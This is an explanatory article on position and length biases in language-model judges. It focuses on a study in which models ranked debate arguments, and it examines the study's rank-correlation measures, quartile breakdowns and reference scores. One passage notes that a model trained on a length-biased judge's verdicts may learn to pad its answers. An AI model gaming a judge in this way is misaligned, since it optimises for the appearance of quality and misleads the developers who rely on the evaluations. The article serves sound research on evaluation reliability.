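# Position and length biases when language models judge long ordered text

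## What are position bias and length bias when a model judges a long text?

Position bias and length bias are errors in which a language model's verdict on an item changes with the item's place in the text or with its length, although its merit stays the same. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, gave debates to several large language models and told them to list the arguments "from strong to weak", by their logical strength and by how they attack and support one another. A short debate of this kind, about random sobriety tests for drivers, has eight numbered arguments. The first is that random tests deter drunk driving. The third is that many countries have tested drivers at random for some time and have seen no real fall in drunk driving. The eighth is that police find most of the drivers they catch through tip-offs, chases and stops of suspects. When the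 models had only the basic instruction, their rankings matched a reference ranking most closely for the shortest arguments, and the match also varied with the arguments' position in the debate.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, ranks, compares or criticises text on request. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function that takes an instruction and one or more candidate texts and returns a score, a preference or a ranking, sometimes with a written explanation.

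Such a judge may work with a long ordered text, meaning a long input whose parts come in a sequence, in four tasks. It may rank items inside one text, as in the sobriety debate, or name the winner of a whole debate. It may also look for flaws in a document such as a report, or compare two long outputs, such as two research reports on the same question. The candidate outputs that Chen and colleagues collected average about 9,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the answers in most earlier test sets for judges average fewer than 500.

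The wording of the prompt also matters. The sobriety case uses a plain prompt, which several papers call "vanilla" and which only states the task. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, in this case other debates with their correct rankings. A prompt with a single example is one-shot, and a prompt with none is zero-shot. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it gives the verdict. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by adding "Let's think step by step". Sanayei and colleagues went further and had the model comment on each argument, list which arguments attack or support which others, and then rank them. A prompt can combine both techniques by including reasoning in its worked examples. Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of reasoning without any such prompt.

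### Preference and uneven accuracy

Researchers use "position bias" to mean two different things. One is a tendency to favour certain positions over others, an early and influential definition from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The paper also defines verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers, even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate. More exact names for these two biases are position preference and length preference.

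Some papers use the same terms for a judge whose accuracy varies with position or length. Li and colleagues say a model has position bias if its performance changes with the position of the correct item. Sanayei and colleagues report a length bias because the models ranked short arguments more accurately than longer ones. More exact names for these effects are position-dependent accuracy and length-dependent accuracy. A judge that is less accurate on the middle of a text is not necessarily biased against the middle, because it may score it too high as often as too low.

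An invented example shows the difference between the two. Two judges give each of six speeches a score out of ten. Three speeches come from early in a debate and three from late in it, and the early speeches have the same true merits as the late ones.

| | Early speeches | Late speeches |
|---|---|---|
| True merit | 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 |
| Judge 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 5, 7, 9 |
| Judge 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 8, 6, 4 |

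Judge 1 scores every early speech one point too low and every late speech one point too high. Early speeches average 5 and late ones 7, although both groups deserve 6, so the judge has a position preference for late speeches. It is still equally accurate on both groups, because it ranks the speeches perfectly within each and misses every score by exactly one point. Judge 2 gives both groups the average they deserve, so it has no position preference, but it scores the early speeches exactly right and ranks the late ones in reverse order. If the columns are relabelled "short" and "long", the same numbers show the difference between length preference and length-dependent accuracy.

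A debater can exploit Judge 1 by speaking late, but anyone who knows about the one-point tilt can subtract it. Judge 2 gives no debater a systematic advantage, but adding or subtracting a constant won't fix its late verdicts.

When a judge must choose between two answers, uneven accuracy across positions and a preference for one position amount to the same thing. Suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders, and is right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first but only 60% of the time when it comes second. It then picks the first answer 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, or 60% overall. This may explain why both are called position bias, since much of the early work on judges compared pairs of short answers. When a judge ranks many items within one text, either can occur without the other.

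### Arbitrary and meaningful order

Whether a position effect counts as an error also depends on what the order is for. In some tasks the order is arbitrary, as with the options of a multiple-choice question, or twenty documents that a search system gives a model when only one contains the answer. Li and colleagues call the ideal for such cases permutation invariance, which means that a model's average score should stay about the same however the items are shuffled. They tested this by moving the correct option to A, B, C and D in turn without changing the questions. Any systematic change in the results is then an error by the model.

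Even a perfect judge of a debate would take the order of the arguments into account, because a reply can be hard to understand without the claim it answers. In the sobriety debate, the fifth argument is that states with checkpoints have had a 20% reduction in alcohol-related crashes, and the sixth is a reply that habitual drunk drivers are unlikely to respond to deterrence. Someone who read the reply without the claim would have to guess what it was answering. When Sanayei and colleagues reordered the arguments of their debates but kept every attack and support between them, the rankings from Llama 3 70B, the only model they tested this way, generally moved further from the reference. They take this as a sign that the model relies more on the flow of the dialogue than on the structure of the argument. That may be so, but a careful human reader would probably also find the reordered debates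 harder to follow.

Position can also legitimately affect a verdict. The last argument in a debate goes unanswered, and a fair judge may rate it higher for that reason. Counting debate verdicts by position therefore mixes bias with deserved credit. This problem doesn't arise with multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options doesn't affect which one is correct.

Many tasks contain both arbitrary and meaningful order. When a judge compares two reports, the order of the reports is arbitrary, but the order of sections inside each report is not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for rival answers to a question over several rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so the order of their texts within a round was arbitrary, while the order of the rounds mattered.

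### The measures

Studies of these biases mainly use four measures. To illustrate the ones that compare rankings, suppose the correct order of five arguments is A, B, C, D, E, and a judge returns B, C, A, D, E.

Spearman's rho starts from the distance d between each item's deserved rank and the rank that the judge gave it. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Argument A has dropped two places while B and C have each risen one, so the squared distances add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

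Kendall's tau looks at pairs. Five items form ten pairs, and for each pair one asks whether the judge put the two items in the right order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

The judge reversed two pairs (A with B, and A with C) and ordered the other eight correctly, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both measures range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and random orderings average 0.

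Tau and rho do not always change together. A judge that returns B, A, C, E, D also reverses two pairs and gets a tau of 0.6, but its rho rises to 0.8 because no item has moved more than one place. Rho penalises large displacements more heavily, while tau counts only how many pairs are out of order, so Sanayei and colleagues report both.

Judges that hand out marks often give two texts the same one. Chen and colleagues therefore use a version called tau-b, which keeps the same numerator but divides by

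√((R + W + T₁)(R + W + T₂)),

where R and W are the numbers of pairs in the right and the wrong order, T₁ counts the pairs that only the judge ties and T₂ the pairs that only the reference ties. A judge that ties A with B and gets everything else right scores 9/√(10 × 9), or about 0.95.

Rho and tau measure how good a ranking is. To see whether quality depends on position, one needs a comparison across positions, and the simplest is the gap between the best and the worst. If eₖ is the judge's accuracy when the correct item stands in place k, then

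Δ = max eₖ − min eₖ.

If a judge must find the right document among five, and its accuracy is 90%, 84%, 78%, 80% and 88% as that document moves from first place to fifth, the gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, or 12 percentage points. Li and colleagues report this gap for every model they test. The same subtraction across groups of items, such as the short, medium and long arguments of a debate, gives the spread. Neither number shows which position or group has the lowest accuracy, so the individual accuracies are worth reporting too.

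The inconsistency rate comes from an order swap, in which the judge sees the same two candidates again the other way round. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives a compact definition. Let J(x, y) be +1 if the judge prefers the text it sees first, −1 if it prefers the other and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge reverses its sign when the texts change places, so

inconsistency rate = share of pairs for which J(x, y) ≠ −J(y, x).

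On 1,120 pairs of answers, the rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the small, older Llama3-8B-Instruct. Definitions vary slightly between papers. Chen and colleagues count only contradictory preferences, where the judge picks the same position both times, while the formula above also counts a win that turns into a tie as inconsistent.

An inconsistency rate doesn't show whether a judge prefers one position. The ten pairs from the five arguments make twenty showings, because each pair is shown in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the same argument in both orders on six pairs, and picks whichever argument is shown first on the other four. Its inconsistency rate is 40%, and it has picked the argument shown first in 14 of the 20 showings. Another judge is also inconsistent on four pairs, but it picks the argument shown first both times on two of them and the argument shown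 second both times on the other two. Its inconsistency rate is also 40%, but it has picked the argument shown first in only 10 of the 20 showings.

Real judges show both patterns. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on short answers. Kimi K2.5 chose the first answer at a rate 0.004 away from an even split, yet changed 9.5% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. Other judges are strongly one-sided. *BayesJudge* (2026) classed 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons of summaries as affected by position. The model picked the second summary in both orders in 794 of them, and the first summary in both orders in one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the corresponding counts were 68 and 38, out of 142.

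A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to order. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore repeat the identical prompt several times and record the share of runs that give the most common answer. A change after a swap can be attributed to position only when that share is high. A judge with stable verdicts can still be biased. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but had the largest position preference of the 21 judges.

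Swapping the order of the texts also fails to detect a preference for length. A judge that always chooses the longer text will choose it in either order, so its inconsistency rate will be zero. A test for length preference has to relate the verdicts to the lengths of the texts, or change the length while holding the content fixed.

### Where the biases do harm

Developers now use LLM judges to grade other models, and Norman and colleagues call this the dominant way of evaluating language models. A judge's position preference has a limited effect on the results if each contestant appears in each position equally often, but a large effect if one side always appears in the same position. Norman and colleagues describe a standard way of loading RewardBench, a common test set for judges, that always puts the better answer first. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100% on it.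 They shuffled the order before running their tests.

Judges also supply training signals. *FairJudge* (2026) lists preference learning and supervision pipelines among their uses, and in these a model learns from the judge's verdicts. If the judge favours length, the model may learn to pad its answers. For this reason, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats position bias as a problem of reward design, and points to training schemes that reward a judge both for being correct and for giving the same verdict when the order changes.

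Bias matters even more in debates between AI systems, because these debates are meant to let a weaker judge supervise stronger models. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. Model judges who followed the debate answered questions about the story correctly 76% of the time, against 48% for judges who saw only the question and the possible answers. The same judges also favoured certain positions and longer arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore judged every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, and capped the length of each argument. In their early trials, one method of revising arguments had raised the win rate but also made the arguments much longer, so they could not tell whether the arguments had become stronger.

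## How does a quartile breakdown work, and what did it show for debates?

A quartile breakdown sorts the items in a text by position or length, divides them into four groups of about equal size, and measures a judge's accuracy in each group. Sanayei and colleagues used one to test whether language models rank some arguments in a debate more accurately than others. The models saw only the numbered arguments and had to infer which ones attacked or supported which.

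### The debates and the models

The debates come from a collection that Cabrio and Villata built to test software for analysing arguments, described in *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments* (2014). Most are from Debatepedia and ProCon, two websites that gather arguments for and against contested proposals. Cabrio and Villata turned each debate's title into a statement and made it the first argument. They then added users' opinions in chronological order and linked each one to the argument it attacked or supported, either the title statement or an earlier opinion.

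The rest of the material is the play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury argues over a murder charge. Cabrio and Villata picked out the jurors' arguments by hand, left out lines that could not stand alone and filled in missing context. In one exchange, a juror relies on an old man's testimony that he heard the accused yell a threat. Another juror attacks this argument by doubting that the old man could have heard the threat, and a third supports that doubt by pointing to the noise of the elevated railway.

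A second annotator independently labelled a sample from each source. The two annotators' agreement was 0.70 for the website debates and 0.74 for the play, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cabrio and Villata call this satisfactory, but the annotators still sometimes disagreed about how two arguments were related.

Sanayei and colleagues call the website debates DebatePedia. They used three of the 22 as worked examples in their prompts and tested the models on the other 19, which contain 242 arguments, about 13 per debate. They also used all three acts of the play, which contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments. Each argument replies to at most one other, but an argument can receive several replies, up to 11 for the most contested claims.

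The four main models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, Command R+ from Cohere and Llama 3 70B Instruct from Meta. All four date from 2024 and are now several generations old. The researchers tried six prompts, ran each model three times and averaged the results. They set the temperature to 0.7, which controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run.

### The reference ranking

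Measuring a ranking's accuracy requires a correct ranking to compare it with. Sanayei and colleagues calculated theirs with QuAD (quantitative argumentation debate), a method that scores each argument between 0 and 1 based on the attacks and supports it receives. Unlike the models, QuAD was given the links between the arguments.

Baroni, Romano and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic evaluation of design alternatives with quantitative argumentation*, developed the method for engineers who have to choose between competing designs. Suppose an argument starts with a score θ, its attackers have final scores a₁, a₂ and so on, and its supporters have final scores s₁, s₂ and so on. QuAD works out one score from the attacks alone and another from the supports alone:

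attacked score = θ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

supported score = 1 − (1 − θ) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

An argument with only attackers gets the attacked score, and one with only supporters gets the supported score. An argument with both gets the average of the two scores, so that attacks and supports count equally. An argument with no replies keeps its starting score. A reply's strength depends on its own replies, so the calculation starts with the unanswered arguments and works back to the title claim.

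The multiplication gives strong replies more effect than weak ones. It also means each further attack removes a share of the argument's remaining strength, so an already weak argument loses less than a strong one.

Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a starting score of 0.5. Baroni and colleagues had shown that this is the neutral choice, because an argument with evenly matched attackers and supporters keeps its starting score only if that score is 0.5. An argument that started at 0.8 and had one attacker and one supporter, each scoring 0.5, would end at 0.65.

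The sobriety-test debate shows the method at work. Its eight arguments get these scores:

| Argument | Replies it receives | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (many countries have seen no real fall) | support from 4 | 0.75 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 1 (random tests deter drunk driving) | attack from 3; support from 2, 5 and 7 | 0.4922 |
| 5 (checkpoints cut crashes by 20%) | attack from 6 | 0.25 |
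| 7 (random tests beat the alternatives) | attack from 8 | 0.25 |

Arguments 2, 4, 6 and 8 have no replies, so their scores stay at 0.5. Support from argument 4 raises argument 3's score to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Arguments 5 and 7 each have one attacker with a score of 0.5, which halves their scores to 0.25.

Argument 1 has one attacking reply, from argument 3, and three supporting replies. The attack alone would lower its value to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The supporting replies alone would raise it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8594. The average of the two results is 0.4922, just below its starting value of 0.5.

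Half of the arguments in this ranking tie at 0.5, although the models were instructed to list all eight in order. The title claim ranks below four arguments that nobody answered. Because links always run from a later argument to an earlier one, the last argument in a debate can never receive a reply and always scores 0.5.

Changing a single label can also change the reference a great deal. If an annotator had marked argument 4 as an attack on argument 3, argument 3 would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. Argument 1 would then rise to 0.617 and move from sixth place to first.

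Small changes can also make scores jump. If argument 1 had no supporters, it would score 0.125, but a single supporter as weak as argument 5 would triple that to 0.375. Baroni and colleagues defend this by arguing that a claim for which nobody can find even weak support deserves a heavy penalty. They leave open whether the rule suits every setting.

A more basic problem is that QuAD doesn't account for the arguments' content. Argument 2 cites a review of the scientific literature and argument 8 cites nothing, but both score 0.5 because nobody replied to either. The prompt's criteria included logical strength as well as attacks and supports, so a model that ranked argument 2 higher because of its evidence would have followed the instructions but would get no credit under the reference.

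Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments may differ in their initial strength. They chose QuAD partly because earlier research had found that its principles fit people's judgements of argument strength. However, scores of this type may measure something other than persuasiveness. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that also scores arguments only by how other arguments attack and defend them, and its scores did not correlate with people's judgements of which arguments were convincing. The rank correlations in the debate study are therefore best read as agreement with one formal account of argument strength.

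### From one ranking to four scores

After the models had ranked all the arguments in a debate, Sanayei and colleagues sorted the DebatePedia arguments by their place in the debate, divided them into quartiles, and compared the models' order with the reference order in each quartile. They repeated this with the arguments sorted by length in tokens. Dividing the arguments into quartiles changes neither ranking, because the models' rankings and the reference scores both come from the whole debate.

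Suppose a judge ranks the eight arguments in the sobriety debate 3, 2, 1, 5, 7, 4, 8, 6 (an invented ranking). Each quartile contains two arguments, and the judge gets their order either right or wrong. Length in the table is the number of words.

| Quartile | Arguments by position | Judge's order | Arguments by length | Judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest or shortest) | 1 and 2 | right | 1 and 3 | right |
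| 2 | 3 and 4 | right | 5 and 8 | wrong |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | wrong | 2 and 7 | right |
| 4 (latest or longest) | 7 and 8 | wrong | 4 and 6 | no right order |

Sorting the arguments by position shows that the judge's ranking is right for the first half of the debate and wrong for the second, but sorting them by length shows no such trend. Arguments 4 and 6 have the same reference score, so neither order of the two is correct.

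The average debate has only about three arguments in each quartile. A single debate would provide almost no evidence, so the study combines 19. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers calculated a correlation within each debate and averaged the results, or pooled the arguments into four groups of about 60, one for each quartile.

Under either method, the breakdown can show that a judge's accuracy is uneven, but not which arguments the judge favours. Suppose the invented judge moved arguments 7 and 8 to the top of its list, giving 7, 8, 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 6. It would strongly favour the end of the debate, but every entry in the position column would stay the same because the order within each pair would not change.

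A test for position preference would compare the places a group of arguments received with the places it should have received. If tied arguments share the average of their places, arguments 7 and 8 should have an average place of 5.5, based on the reference ranking. In the altered list, their average is 1.5, four places too high. The study's quartile results don't include this kind of comparison.

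The breakdown also leaves out most of the ranking. A debate with 12 arguments has 66 pairs, and if each quartile has three arguments, only 12 of those pairs fall within a quartile. The other 54 compare arguments from different quartiles, and those are the pairs that a preference for early or short arguments would affect.

### Results with the plain prompt

Sanayei and colleagues report these averages for the four models on DebatePedia with the plain prompt:

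| | Quartile 1 | Quartile 2 | Quartile 3 | Quartile 4 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first: rho | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Length, shortest first: tau | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Position, earliest first: rho | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Position, earliest first: tau | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

If we ignore ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.38 for the shortest arguments means that the models put about 69% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 54% for the third length quartile and just under 50% for the third position quartile.

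Length and position seem to matter about equally. Rho varies slightly more with position, while tau varies slightly more with length.

Accuracy fell from the shortest arguments to the third quartile and then partly recovered. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that short arguments are easier for a model to process, that medium ones may not give it enough context, and that the longest ones may give it enough to make up for some of the difficulty. This is conjecture, since no experiment in the paper varied the length of an argument while keeping its content fixed. Lack of context also doesn't explain why the models did best on the shortest arguments, which normally provide even less context than medium ones.

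In these debates, the two middle quartiles produced both the best result (0.31) and the worst (−0.04), while the beginning and the end were almost equal. This also differs from the familiar pattern when a model has to find a single fact in a long input, where it often does best if the fact is near the beginning or the end and worst if it is in the middle. Comparing only the middle half with the two ends would have given averages of about 0.14 and 0.19 and missed most of the variation.

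Sanayei and colleagues propose that models judge later arguments more accurately because having read more of the debate makes it easier to work out how an argument relates to the others. This is also a conjecture, and the results fit it poorly. If it were right, accuracy should rise through the debate, but the third quartile scored far lower than the second, and the last scored only 0.01 higher than the first.

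Some of the unevenness may come from the reference ranking. Late arguments have had fewer chances to attract replies, so more of them probably score exactly 0.5, and a quartile full of ties has little order for a model to match. The first quartile always contains the title claim, whose score often depends on many other arguments. Length and position can also be hard to separate. In the sobriety debate, the title claim comes first and is also the shortest argument, at 11 words against 27 for the next shortest. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, since each quartile contains few arguments.

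With the plain prompt, the average tau was 0.09 for whole DebatePedia debates, compared with about 0.24 across the four length quartiles and 0.16 across the four position quartiles. The models may therefore have been worse at comparing a short argument with a long one than at comparing two of similar length. A length preference would produce this difference in tau, but so might the way the study handled ties or combined small groups, so the difference is only a reason to test for a preference directly.

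### Longer debates

The three acts of *Twelve Angry Men* also allow a comparison between whole debates of different sizes. The table gives Spearman's rho, averaged over the four models, for the plain prompt and for a chain-of-thought prompt with three worked examples.

| | Act 1 (39 arguments) | Act 2 (33) | Act 3 (11) | DebatePedia (about 13 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
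| Few-shot chain-of-thought prompt | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

For the play, both prompts produced their best result on the shortest act. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that smaller inputs consistently lead to better rankings. They suggest that longer debates are more complex and that models may have trouble with long contexts.

The evidence for a size effect is weaker than "consistently" implies. Act 2 is shorter than Act 1, but the models did worse on it with both prompts. With the plain prompt, they also did about as badly on the small DebatePedia debates as on Act 1, which has three times as many arguments. They did much better on DebatePedia with the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, but all three worked examples in that prompt came from DebatePedia, so the examples may have helped more there than with the play.

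Results for individual models vary even more. These are their rho values with the plain prompt:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.11 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| Command R+ | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The paper states that every model does better on Act 3, but Claude 3 Sonnet did better on Act 1 with this prompt. Llama 3 70B scored almost the same on both. GPT-4o and Command R+ account for most of the short act's advantage in the plain-prompt average.

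The play is also famous, and the models may have seen its script during training. Sanayei and colleagues raise this possibility because models that did fairly well on an act with the plain prompt did much better when the prompt included an example. Claude 3 Sonnet went from 0.26 to 0.46 on Act 1 with one example. They suspect the examples may have helped the models recall memorised text. If so, differences between acts could partly reflect how well a model has memorised each one.

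A second task in the study supports an effect of size more clearly. The researchers compared the links (attacks and supports) that the models had listed under the chain-of-thought prompts with the annotators' links. They scored the match with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's links that were correct with the share of the true links it found. With the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the average F1 was 0.45 for Act 1, 0.54 for Act 2 and 0.70 for Act 3. GPT-4o scored 0.39, 0.63 and 0.90.

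Part of this difference is built into the task. An argument in Act 3 has on average between five and six earlier arguments it could address, while an argument in Act 1 has between 19 and 20. A model would find fewer links in the longer act even if it read both equally well. Wrong links could still lead to wrong rankings, and in the study, the prompts that gave the best links generally gave the best rankings.

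Newer models also have trouble ranking many arguments at once. Misra and colleagues gave machine-written debates to six models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared the models' rankings. The average tau between two models was 0.34 for debates with 40 arguments and 0.31 for debates with 20. In one debate about police searches, one model ranked an argument fifth out of 20 and another ranked it last.

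Giving the models a definition of the kind of strength to look for did not solve the problem. Agreement rose to 0.39 in the debates with 40 arguments and dropped to 0.06 in the debates with 20.

Agreement between models is not the same as accuracy, but these results suggest that "input size" needs a more exact definition. Halving the number of arguments did not make the models agree more, but the arguments in the smaller debates were about twice as long, so both kinds of debate came to between 1,700 and 1,900 tokens. In *Twelve Angry Men*, an act with more arguments is also likely to be a longer text, so comparing its three acts cannot separate the effect of argument count from that of text length.

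## How far can a quartile breakdown be trusted?

A quartile breakdown can suggest where a judge's accuracy is uneven, but the one in the debate study used too few arguments to confirm the pattern it showed.

### Small samples

A typical quartile of three untied arguments has six possible orders, but Spearman's rho can take only four values. It is 1 for the correct order, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped, −0.5 if one argument has moved from one end to the other, and −1 for the reverse order. The debates in Cabrio and Villata's collection have 7 to 25 arguments. In the smallest debates, a quartile has only one or two arguments, so rho is 1, −1 or undefined.

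Sanayei and colleagues report no margins of error for the quartiles, but we can estimate them roughly with simple formulas, whether the researchers averaged these small correlations or pooled the arguments from all 19 debates.

Pooling would put about 60 arguments in each quartile. MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* gives the variance of rho as 1/(N − 1) when two rankings of N items are unrelated. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is then 1/√59, or about 0.13. Even if a judge is equally accurate in all four quartiles, its measured scores will differ. The highest will exceed the lowest by 2.059 standard errors on average, according to Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*. The expected spread is 0.27 even though the true spread is zero.

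Averaging the small correlations would be noisier. If a judge guesses, a rho computed from three items has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the average over 19 debates has a standard error of 0.16, so the expected spread is 0.33. The study's spreads with the plain prompt were 0.31 for length and 0.35 for position.

These estimates are for a single ranking of each debate, whereas each published score averages three runs of each of four models, which removes some but not all of the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the noise in a test result into two parts. Repeated runs reduce the part that comes from randomness in a model's answers, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong answers, three runs remove four-ninths of the variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds.

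Using several models has a similar limit, because all four ranked the same 19 debates and were scored against the same reference ranking. If the models' errors were independent, averaging would halve the standard error of the pooled method to about 0.065 and the expected spread to 0.13. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expected spread would be 0.21.

A spread of 0.35 would be nearly four standard deviations above the chance average if the errors were independent, but less than one if averaging did not reduce them at all. Without quartile scores for each model, readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

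An average can also hide differences between models. *BayesJudge* estimated the position preferences of three judges on a scale where zero means no preference and negative numbers mean a preference for the second text. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their average, about −1, overstates the preference of the first two models and understates that of Claude Haiku 4.5.

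The shape of the results, with a low third quartile and a partial recovery in the fourth, is no more certain than the spread. *Against quantiles* (Bennette and Vickers, 2012) criticises a similar inference in a study of the hormone estradiol and prostate cancer. Compared with men in the lowest quartile of estradiol, men in the next three had odds ratios of 0.53, 0.40 and 0.56, and the study concluded that the relationship was not linear. But the 95% interval around the 0.40 ran from 0.23 to 0.70, which includes both other values.

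### The pairs that drop out

Because the breakdown leaves out pairs of arguments from different quartiles, a judge can score perfectly in every quartile and still rank the whole debate very poorly. In a debate with 13 arguments, a judge could get all 15 pairs within quartiles right and the other 63 wrong. It would score 1 in every quartile, but its tau for the whole debate would be −0.62.

Pooling the debates doesn't restore the missing pairs, and the comparisons it adds between arguments from different debates can inflate agreement with the reference. Ranks go up to 25 in the largest debate but only to 7 in the smallest. If the researchers pooled the ranks without rescaling them, even a random ranking would seem to agree with the reference, because both would have higher numbers for the larger debates.

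In the eight-argument sobriety debate, only 4 of the 28 pairs fall within a quartile. The reference puts argument 3 first, then arguments 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a tie, then argument 1, and finally 5 and 7 in a tie. Here are two invented rankings of the same debate:

| | Ranking, strongest first |
|---|---|
| Judge A | 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7 |
| Judge B | 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 |

Judge A ranks each quarter of the debate above all later quarters, and Judge B does the opposite. Within each quarter, both agree with the reference, ranking 2 above 1, 3 above 4, 6 above 5 and 8 above 7, so both get a perfect score in all four position quartiles. Of the 21 pairs across the whole debate that have a correct order, Judge A gets 15 right and Judge B gets 10.

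### Ties and confounding

Tied reference scores lower the highest rho a judge can get. Suppose two of the three arguments in a quartile have the same reference score and share a rank. A judge that has to list all three in order can only get a rho of 0.87, 0 or −0.87, so even a flawless list falls short of 1. If all three are tied, rho is undefined. The last quartile, which probably has the most unanswered arguments, may therefore have a lower maximum rho than the others.

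The effect also depends on how Sanayei and colleagues handled tied reference scores. They sorted the scores from highest to lowest but do not say how they ordered equal ones. If tied arguments share a rank in the sobriety debate, the best possible list gets a rho of 0.93. If the software put tied arguments in numerical order, lists that fit the scores equally well could get anything from 0.74 to 1. Of these lists, the one that also ordered tied arguments from earliest to latest would get the 1, so a preference for early arguments would raise a judge's score.

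Confounding is a separate problem. When two properties vary together, the effect of one can look like an effect of the other. The title claim always comes first, and it tends to be short in other debates as well as the sobriety one. "Coca can be classified as a narcotic" has seven words, while the opinions that follow it often run to several sentences. The title claim may also receive most of the replies, which could make it hard to rank. In the sobriety debate, it gets four of the seven.

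All 19 title claims are in the earliest quartile and make up nearly a third of it. Many of them are probably also in the shortest quartile. But title claims can't explain the whole pattern, because with the plain prompt the models scored 0.42 on the shortest arguments and 0.18 on the earliest. If the two groups share many title claims, most of that gap must come from the other arguments.

Controlling for a third property can make an apparent length effect disappear. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a judge's scores for machine-written test items varied with the items' difficulty, their length and the length of the judge's own explanation. When the researchers held explanation length constant, the effects of difficulty and item length were no longer statistically significant. Item length could still have affected the scores. If long items lead to long explanations, and long explanations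 lead to errors, holding explanation length constant hides part of the effect.

### Reordering the same debates

The reordering experiment with Llama 3 70B is a stronger test of whether order matters than the quartile comparison. Sanayei and colleagues tried five random orders of each debate without changing the wording, the links or the reference scores. A change in accuracy therefore can't be due to differences between the arguments, which could explain a gap between quartiles.

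The table compares the average rho for the original and rearranged debates, with the standard deviation for the rearranged ones in brackets.

| Prompt | DebatePedia, original | DebatePedia, reordered | *Twelve Angry Men*, original | *Twelve Angry Men*, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.04 | −0.14 (0.15) | 0.09 | 0.11 (0.08) |
| One-shot | 0.16 | −0.01 (0.16) | 0.15 | 0.13 (0.08) |
| Few-shot | 0.29 | 0.01 (0.19) | 0.25 | 0.16 (0.09) |
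| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 0.24 | 0.06 (0.19) | 0.38 | 0.33 (0.10) |
| One-shot chain-of-thought | 0.32 | 0.29 (0.15) | 0.23 | 0.05 (0.14) |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 0.45 | 0.34 (0.13) | 0.35 | 0.17 (0.11) |

Rho fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The average drop was 0.16 for DebatePedia and 0.08 for the play, and the largest was 0.28, for DebatePedia with the few-shot prompt.

Three results barely changed. Two were for the play, with the plain and one-shot prompts, where the model was already so inaccurate that it had little accuracy to lose. The third was for DebatePedia with the one-shot chain-of-thought prompt, where rho only fell from 0.32 to 0.29, so rearranging a debate doesn't always make the model much less accurate. But with the same prompt, rho fell by 0.18 on the play, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

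None of the 12 changes is as large as two standard deviations, so the original order could be one of the better orders without being exceptional. The number of drops is still suggestive, but the 12 comparisons all use the same model and only two sets of debates, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence.

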